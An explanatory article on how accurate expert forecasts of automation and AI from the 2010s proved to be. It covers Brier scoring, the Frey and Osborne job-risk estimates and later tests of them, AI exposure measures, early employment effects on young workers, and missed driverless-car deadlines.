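# How well experts predicted automation and AI in the 2010s, and how far to trust their forecasts now

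## How can a prediction about automation be scored?

Automation forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do, when people will use them, and what will happen to the jobs involved. In the 2010s, economists, AI researchers, executives and futurists made many such forecasts, often with dates, about driverless cars, machine translation, the share of American jobs that computers might take over, and other subjects. Many of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. Researchers have since asked similar people similar questions about far more capable AI, and past accuracy is one of the few ways to judge how far to trust the new answers.

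Predictions about automation are hard to score, partly because a sentence like "AI will replace radiologists" can mean several things, some of which can come true while others don't.

### Capability, deployment and employment

A capability forecast is a prediction that AI will be able to do a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. A deployment forecast is a prediction that a system will be in real use at a stated scale by a stated date. An employment forecast is a prediction about the number of jobs or workers, which depends on demand, prices and policy as well as technology.

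Suppose a forecaster in 2012 made one prediction of each kind about chest X-rays. The capability forecast is that by 2020 software will detect pneumonia on test images at least as well as specialists. That forecast comes true early. CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, came out in 2017, and Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, says it was more accurate than a panel of board-certified radiologists.

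The deployment forecast, that by 2025 software will read most American chest X-rays with no doctor involved, is wrong. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and fully autonomous reading was rare. Some of the reasons are technical. For example, a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals other than the one it was trained on. US regulators also demand much more of software that works alone than of software that assists a physician, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed.

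The employment forecast, that there would be fewer radiologists in 2025 than in 2012, also fails. It could have failed even if the deployment forecast had come true. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. As American hospitals moved from film to digital in the 2000s, imaging per insured patient rose 60 percent in eight years. The number of radiologists has kept growing even as the software has improved. Some systems now draft preliminary interpretations, as Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, yet American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

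So "was the forecaster right about X-rays?" has no single answer.

### Resolution and the Brier score

Resolution is the decision, under rules fixed in advance, about whether a forecast event happened. Those rules can affect a forecast more than the technology does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asked one of its panels how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these seven famous mathematics problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he checked the Clay Institute's rules and found that a solution doesn't count until at least two years after publication. A correct proof from 2026 would therefore miss the 2027 deadline.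 Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027 and 40 percent for 2030. His 2 percent mostly reflects the waiting period rather than a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability.

Once the outcome is known, a probability forecast is usually measured by its Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state a probability they didn't believe. The score for one forecast is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their scores, and lower is better.

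Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and only the last two happen.

| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Did not happen (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Happened (1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | Happened (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.27, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.09. Nearly all of it comes from the 50% forecast, which was more uninformative than wrong. If the 90% event had not happened, its square would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time.

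Levermore (2023), who scored a set of AI researchers' forecasts from 2016, gives some reference points. A score of 0 means complete confidence in everything that happened and none in anything that did not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. Picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores about 0.33 on average, so random guessing is worse than a shrug. The worst possible score is 1. (Brier's own version ran from 0 to 2, because it added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain". Scores from older papers need halving.)

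For scores in between, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, suggests taking the square root. The root of 0.09 is 0.3, and a forecaster who gave a 70% chance to everything that happened and 30% to everything that didn't would get the same score. A root of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If the score were the plain gap, saying 70% would give an average score of 0.42 and saying 100% would give 0.30. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating would help. With squares, saying 70% gives 0.21 and saying 100% gives 0.30. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *f* should expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term,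 and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the stated chance was higher, but the probabilities were far enough off that Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster put only ten events at 70%, five or nine of them could easily happen.

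Good calibration is also easy to achieve, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, because anyone can forecast coin flips at 50%. Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster ought to beat.

In the classic case, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment in 1884. Finley had made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6 percent of them were right. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the figures. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and Finley forecast 28 of them, with 72 false alarms. Those 28 hits suggest some real skill, but the percentage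 of correct forecasts was the wrong way to measure it.

The Brier score has the same problem. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, the same as in the worked example above, without being able to tell one event from another. The familiar 0.25 is a demanding standard only when events are about as likely as not. Much AI forecasting is about things that either keep changing steadily or probably won't happen soon, and simple rules are hard to beat on those questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, it compared the participants with two such rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

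### What makes old predictions hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that very little could be learned from past forecasting exercises. Some old forecasts are easy to score, such as a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score, because nobody can say whether a chess program would have qualified.

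Predictions without probabilities are just as hard to score. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance and a poor one if they gave each 90%. Most of the long-range forecasting exercises that Muehlhauser found gave no probabilities, or used only words like "likely", which people use for very different odds.

Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put about 47 percent of US employment "at risk" from computerization, with a loose time frame of a decade or two. They based the figure on whether current equipment could do all the tasks of a job, given enough data. That makes it a forecast of capability, though a reader could easily take it for a count of jobs about to disappear.

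Predictions that a task will become "feasible" are only slightly easier to score. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when various tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't show that it isn't, since labs may have had no interest in the task or may have kept their results private. Levermore counted only what labs had disclosed, and warned that this probably understated what they could do.

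Wording this loose leaves room for generous scoring, which is most tempting when forecasters grade themselves. The 1964 forecaster could have cited the chess program as support. Outsiders also have to make judgment calls. Levermore published a justification for each verdict but still called them a little subjective. Often nobody scores the forecasts at all. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range forecasting exercises, or their funders, had ever gone back to check the results.

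The last difficulty is selection, because famous predictions are not a random sample of all predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. A decade later, Mousa, Knowable Magazine and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones and a co-author, 2026) still cite the remark. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz answered Hinton at the time with a milder prediction, that radiologists who use AI would replace radiologists who don't. Of the three articles, only Knowable Magazine's, which draws on an interview with Langlotz, mentions his prediction. People remember bold claims and pick the ones that suit their argument. Muehlhauser observes that writers list either old forecasts that look prescient or embarrassing ones, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works.

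A fairer method is to score every question in a set written in advance, including the dull ones. Some selection remains, because short-range questions resolve first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 172 questions, of which only 38 had resolved by the paper's mid-2025 cutoff.

### The forecasters and the forecast sets

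The question that gets the most attention in surveys of AI researchers is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Grace and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used an easier standard, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Other things being equal, the easier standard should produce earlier dates. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is essential, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." An HLMI forecast is therefore about capability, although "more cheaply" makes it depend partly on cost. The same surveys include a separate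 question about full automation of labor, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

A domain expert is a person chosen for knowledge of the subject, not for a forecasting record. The AI surveys chose researchers who had published at leading conferences. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the 2022 tournament took applications and had two analysts sort the applicants by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. These experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the tournament's superforecasters, and effective altruism is a movement with a strong interest in existential risk.

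A superforecaster is someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators first used the term for the top two percent of forecasters in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the company Good Judgment Inc now certifies others. Most questions in Tetlock's project looked only one to six months ahead, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether a forecaster can predict AI in 2040.

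Most of the evidence on automation forecasts comes from the sets below. The last, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the one that answered the Millennium Prize question.

| Forecast set | Who made the forecasts | When | Questions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Future of Employment* | Frey and Osborne | 2013 | 702 occupations | Capability |
| Public statements on driverless cars and radiology | Executives and AI researchers | 2010s | No fixed list | Deployment and employment |
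| First AI researcher survey (Grace and colleagues) | 352 machine learning researchers | 2016 | 32 milestones, plus HLMI and full automation of labor | Capability |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | 169 domain experts and superforecasters | 2022 | 172, not all about AI | Mixed; on AI, mainly capability |
| Third AI researcher survey (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | 39 tasks, plus HLMI and full automation of labor | Capability |
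| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters | 2025 onward | New questions in each wave | Capability and deployment |

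## Did the jobs said to be at high risk of automation disappear?

Most of these jobs did not disappear. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found that the occupations Frey and Osborne had put at high risk in 2013 employed about 7 percent more people by 2018, while employment in the other occupations grew by about 11 percent.

That result bears on two separate claims by Frey and Osborne. They ranked 702 occupations by how easily computers could take them over, then counted the jobs above a cutoff, which made up 47 percent of US employment. The ranking could be sound even if far fewer jobs than that ever disappear.

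### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The ranking began with 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled by hand, drawing on a workshop of machine learning researchers at Oxford. For each occupation, the group looked at a job description and a list of tasks, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of them, assuming plenty of data. Frey and Osborne chose only occupations whose labels they felt sure about. Thirty-seven got a 1, meaning the equipment could do every task, including cashiers, taxi drivers, file clerks and accountants, and the other 33 got a 0, including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

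To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on hundreds of characteristics. They chose nine characteristics to represent three kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery of a high one.

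A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases, then estimated how the nine ratings were related to the labels. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings and doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between ratings and scores. It gives an occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones a probability near 50%.

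They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. It averaged almost 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier therefore agreed well with the people who wrote the labels, but the test didn't compare its probabilities with actual automation.

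Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was above 0.7. These occupations made up 47 percent of employment in 2010. Another 19 percent of employment was at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

The choice of 0.7 as the cut-off for high risk does not follow from the method. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk with other cut-offs, and also with a simpler classifier (a standard logit model) trained on the same labels. They left out the self-employed, so their figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47 percent.

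| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of workers, Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Share of workers, simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% |

So the same ranking can put nearly two-thirds of all workers at high risk, or less than a third. The count also includes all of an occupation's workers if its probability is 0.71 and none of them if it is 0.69.

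The labels are a deeper problem, because the other estimates depend on them. Coelli and Borland found it hard to see how anyone could have labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable. O*NET lists 17 tasks for that occupation, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to how a business runs. The labellers also assumed that plenty of data would be available, which overlooked the work of the many skilled employees who spend their time collecting it. Frey and Osborne argued that dexterity protects a job from automation, but in their final probabilities, occupations that need more dexterity tend to have a higher chance of being automated.

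In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected to rating whole occupations, because machines usually take over single tasks, and an occupation labelled high-risk may still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to the 2013 probabilities, and then calculated a probability for each worker. By this method, only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

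Coelli and Borland think the gap between the 9 percent estimate and Frey and Osborne's higher one comes mainly from coarse survey data, rather than from variety within occupations. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which hides differences between the occupations in each group. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 95% probability of automation and the other with 15%. Half of the workers are above the 70% threshold for high risk. But if the data can't tell the two occupations apart, every worker gets about 55% and nobody is above the threshold. The survey's task questions are also poor at separating routine work from non-routine manual work. The 9 percent figure may still be closer to the truth, but it isn't an independent estimate, because it starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and therefore from the same 70 labels.

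### What the 47 percent was a forecast of

The 47 percent is a capability forecast. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They also declined to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and they acknowledged leaving out several factors: a machine may not be worth buying where labor is cheap, regulators and public opposition can slow adoption, and automating some tasks may just free workers to do others.

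That defense is fair against anyone who reads 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, a mistake that careful readers have made. In an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for example, Handel (2022) at one point describes the estimate as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in 20 years.

But Frey and Osborne contributed to the confusion. They wrote that "high probability occupations are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. In that timeline, a first wave of automation would replace most workers in transportation and logistics and most office support staff, followed by a plateau and then a second wave. Coelli and Borland think the two waves are probably an artifact of the model. When a model like this is trained on labels split almost evenly between one and zero,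 it tends to give occupations probabilities near one or zero, which leaves a gap in the middle that is unrelated to the pace of technology.

The caveats also make the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. Frey and Osborne were predicting whether an occupation is computerizable, and they acknowledged that this can be judged only once computers have taken it over, at some indeterminate point in the future. An occupation might be computerizable even if it still employs a million people in 2040, so nobody can work out a Brier score for the 702 probabilities.

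Economists have used employment instead. Coelli and Borland accept that many forces besides technology affect employment, so their test doesn't require the high-risk jobs to have disappeared. If the ranking is at all accurate about technology, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations ranked near the top for risk than in those near the bottom.

### Did the riskier occupations grow more slowly?

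Employment growth was a little lower in occupations with a higher predicted probability of automation. Coelli and Borland compared these probabilities with employment growth from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Growth over the five years was about 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.006). But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations. When the researchers compared occupations only by whether they were labeled "high risk", the gap was 3.5 points, which chance could easily explain.

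They then tested the probabilities against a baseline. Since 2003 labor economists have sorted occupations into four categories by whether the work is routine and whether it is cognitive or manual. A bank clerk's job is routine and cognitive, for example, and a hairdresser's is manual but not routine. With these categories in the model, the gap linked to Frey and Osborne's probabilities fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The categories alone accounted for 8.2 percent of the variation, and adding the probabilities raised this to 8.4 percent.

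The jobs that Frey and Osborne's method rates as high-risk overlap heavily with those that the older framework classes as routine. Their method puts 81 percent of employment in routine cognitive work (mainly office and sales jobs) at high risk, compared with 12 percent in non-routine cognitive work. Routine cognitive employment grew about 1 percent over five years, while the other three categories grew 11 or 12 percent. The older framework matched job growth better over this period, although Frey and Osborne had called existing frameworks inadequate for technology that reaches beyond routine tasks.

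Five years is a short test of a forecast for "a decade or two", and the US economy was growing throughout. Coelli and Borland also measured from 2010 and reached the same conclusion. One of their secondary results partly supports Frey and Osborne. Employment grew more slowly in the third of jobs that need the least dexterity than in the middle third, as the theory of bottlenecks implies, but it grew no faster in the jobs that need the most dexterity than in the middle third.

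The hand labels seem to fit the job losses better than the probabilities do, but they partly described trends that were already well established. Handel lists 30 occupations that lost especially large numbers of jobs between 1999 and 2018. Eight of them are among the 37 that Frey and Osborne labelled automatable, including data entry keyers, switchboard operators, file clerks and sewing machine operators. None of the 33 they labelled not automatable is on the list. However, most of that period came before the labelling. Handel traces the decline of data entry to the spread of personal computers from the early 1980s, and the decline of sewing machine operators goes back decades.

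The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) reported a more favorable result. It tracked 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of the occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. Job tenure also fell more in the riskier occupations. The OECD concluded that its risk estimates had been good predictors of employment growth.

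Those estimates, however, were the OECD's own, not Frey and Osborne's. The OECD built them from the survey of individual workers, and they put 14 percent of jobs at high risk on average. The figure for the United States was 10 percent, according to Hyee, who summarizes the work for the OECD. The averages also give small occupations as much weight as large ones, and they hide some large errors. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs in the high-risk group, but their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except information technology professionals.

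An occupation's growth rate doesn't show whether its workers lost their jobs, because even in a growing occupation employers may replace staff with people who have other skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used state unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. They calculated how likely workers in each occupation group were to be receiving benefits in each state and month, and compared that with a dozen published measures of automation risk or exposure to AI. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1 percent of the variation. The estimates by Arntz and colleagues explained 10.7 percent, the most of any single measure.

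Even the better figure calls for caution, because Frank and colleagues had data only for very broad occupation groups, and unemployment in an occupation can be high for reasons unrelated to machines, such as seasonal work. All the measures together explained 29.8 percent of the variation, but Frank and colleagues set the weights afterward to fit the unemployment records. The weight on Frey and Osborne's probabilities was close to zero.

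Routine office and sales jobs, which the ranking rated as high-risk, did fare worse than most. But the ranking added almost nothing to a classification economists already had, and it did not help identify which workers were more likely to be unemployed.

### How many jobs went?

Total employment rose in all 21 countries that Georgieff and Milanez studied, by between 3.3 percent in Finland and 23.5 percent in Ireland. Some of that growth was recovery from the financial crisis, but the OECD found that countries with more jobs at high risk of automation in 2012 did not see slower employment growth afterward.

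Handel instead started with particular occupations that four widely read works on automation had named as ones that robots and AI were displacing or would displace. He collected 27 of them with usable BLS data and compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with their growth from 1999 to 2009 and with the growth that the BLS had projected for 2008 to 2018. If AI was causing a break with the past, growth in the later decade should have been much lower than in the earlier one, and much lower than projected.

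| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Laborers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | +3.5% | +2.8% |
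| Loan officers | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the named occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Taken together, the occupations said to be at high risk grew slightly faster than the US workforce as a whole. The BLS had projected that they would have 33.6 million jobs by 2018, and they had 33.5 million. The BLS bases its projections on past trends and research on each occupation, so a fairly simple baseline predicted employment in these occupations better than the automation literature did.

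The individual rows are much less tidy. Programmers, telemarketers and journalists lost jobs faster than in the decade before, and several times faster than the BLS had expected. Handel puts most of this down to other causes: offshoring for programmers, "do not call" registries and caller ID for telemarketers, and the internet's effect on newspaper readership and advertising for journalists. The occupations that shrank were mostly ones that older computing had already affected. The ten that only newer robots and AI seemed to threaten, such as translators and truck drivers, grew 13.9 percent, against a projection of 8.7 percent. (Handel treats radiologists separately, using other data, and their numbers also grew.)

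Handel also found that 81 occupations lost more than 45 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999, and that includes losses from trade and offshoring. If the 47 percent estimate is read as a forecast of jobs lost over two decades, it is more than ten times as high. The 9 percent estimate from Arntz and colleagues is much closer, but it also counts jobs at risk, so low losses don't confirm it.

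Few of the jobs said to be at high risk disappeared, partly because jobs involve more kinds of work than outsiders think. Predictions about lawyers were often based on software that searches documents, but Handel cites an estimate that document review takes up only about 4 percent of the hours lawyers bill. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for 16 years by 2018, yet the number of maids and housekeepers had fallen by only 0.3 percent in a decade.

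Demand also grew. Automated advice made financial planning cheaper, which may have brought in customers who could not have afforded a human advisor, and the number of personal financial advisors rose 30 percent. Warehouses bought robots while online shopping multiplied the number of parcels. Population growth and aging, which have little to do with technology, also raised demand. Frey and Osborne's method put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018, as Coelli and Borland point out.

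Where demand for workers weakened, the supply sometimes shrank too. The OECD found that people with little education were concentrated in the occupations at higher risk of automation, but their employment rate held up about as well as everyone else's, largely because their number fell each year.

Pew Research Center asked directly about the number of jobs in a well-known 2014 report, *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*. It asked 1,896 technology experts whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025"; 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. Pew called this a canvassing and warned that the sample was not representative, because it had invited people who were widely quoted or had made insightful predictions before, and whoever wanted to could answer.

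The no side was probably right. The United States had more jobs in 2025 than in 2014, and robots and AI didn't visibly reduce total employment in any rich country. But rising employment doesn't settle Pew's question, because an economy can add millions of jobs in health care and construction while AI itself destroys more jobs than it creates. No statistical agency counts the jobs AI creates and displaces, and Pew didn't say which countries it meant. Pew also blurred the question when it reported the answers, by describing the yes side as expecting robots and software to displace "significant numbers" of workers, which could happen even if new jobs outnumbered the lost ones.

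If the answer is no, treating the 48 percent as a single group forecast gives the canvass a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Treating each person as completely certain of their answer gives an average score of 0.48, which is worse than picking probabilities at random. Neither score is quite fair, because Pew didn't ask for probabilities. The canvass does show that in 2014 a large group of prominent technologists had no shared view about jobs, even though the great majority agreed that robots and AI would be part of daily life by 2025.

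The people who answered correctly also had different reasons. Some made a forecast about the economy, expecting new kinds of work to replace the old. Others, such as the MIT computer scientist David Clark, made a forecast about technology, doubting that machines would be truly autonomous so soon. Both groups get the same credit on a yes-or-no question.

### Do the newer rankings work any better?

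Almost all of this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Since then, researchers have increasingly replaced Frey and Osborne's ranking with measures of "exposure" to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The most cited measure comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By their estimate, 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half.

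In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill workers, and they rated science and engineering among the safest fields. Using a newer measure, Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in jobs that require more education. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2013 ranking covers robots and every kind of software, while the newer one covers only language models. But someone who used the 2013 list to choose a safe career may have picked one that is highly exposed on the newer measure.

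Newer studies rate jobs by their "exposure" to AI instead of their "risk" of automation, but a high score still doesn't mean that a job will be lost. Halving the time a task takes doesn't necessarily eliminate the job, and may even make the worker more valuable. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain that policy researchers keep using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues to decide which workers need help, although the scores weren't designed for that. The scores also depend heavily on the rater. When another team applied the same rubric with three newer AI models as judges, the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

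Evidence on whether exposure predicts employment is mixed. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Dominski and Lee update their measure of exposure as AI improves. In that study, employment fell and unemployment rose in the more exposed occupations between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a score for how far AI agents could displace workers did not predict which US occupations grew or shrank between 2023 and 2024, although it was associated with job losses within sales.

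Exposure can also be measured by who actually uses AI, but the result can then depend on the choice of data. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares several such measures with the BLS's job projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is worse in occupations whose members use Anthropic's consumer chatbot more, but better in occupations with more AI use at work according to survey data. Because these comparisons are with a projection, they can't show which measure is right, but they suggest that a single exposure score should count for little.

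The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to employment in less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Because this is a relative decline, it does not mean that 16 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it, and they remain when technology firms are excluded.

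Many young workers may be missing from occupations exposed to AI because they were never hired. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in these occupations since late 2022, again mainly among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving jobs any faster. Most forecasts of the 2010s did not describe this kind of damage, because they were about machines replacing people who already had jobs.

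The effect is still too small to show up in broader groups. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. This fits with Kaymak's finding if the trouble is confined to certain occupations, because graduates in nursing or teaching would dilute it. The Yale Budget Lab saw no clear effect of AI on employment in the workforce as a whole as of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

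The newer rankings may reflect a real pattern in who gets hired, which is more than Frey and Osborne's ranking did on its own, but they have not yet shown a large loss of jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much bolder claim in May 2025, predicting that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount. Unlike Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, his prediction is plainly about job losses and has a deadline, though the word "could" leaves some room to dispute in 2030 whether he was right.

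## Were the dated promises about driverless cars and radiology kept?

Most of these promises were not kept. Company leaders missed nearly every date they gave for driverless cars, usually by years, and the United States has more radiologists than it had when Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training them. But the technology did make progress. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, and software could match specialists at reading some kinds of scan about a year after Hinton spoke. Some skeptics of the 2010s were wrong too, though the wording of their predictions makes that harder to see.

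### What company leaders promised

Frey and Osborne gave a loose time frame and no count of jobs lost. The people building driverless cars often named a year, and sometimes a number of vehicles, so their promises are much easier to score.

| Who, where and when | Promise | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, at the signing of California's driverless car law, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within about five years | In September 2017, selected families near Phoenix could take free rides with an employee behind the wheel |
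| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, in a TED talk, March 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years | In late 2019, Google's project served some suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Mark Fields, head of Ford, at a press event, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | A small pilot in Miami, begun that December, with safety drivers |
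| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, in an online essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | In 2021 people drove nearly all Lyft rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota |
| General Motors, in a presentation to investors, November 2017 | Commercial driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise was still testing with safety drivers and had no public service |
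| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, at an investor event, April 2019 | More than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020 | None |

Brin came closest to keeping his promise, largely because he promised so little. An ordinary person who rides with an employee at the wheel arguably does "experience" a self-driving car. The others promised a particular scale or kind of service, and none delivered it by the promised date. Cruise began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in 2022, three years after GM's date. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and closed it permanently in December 2024.

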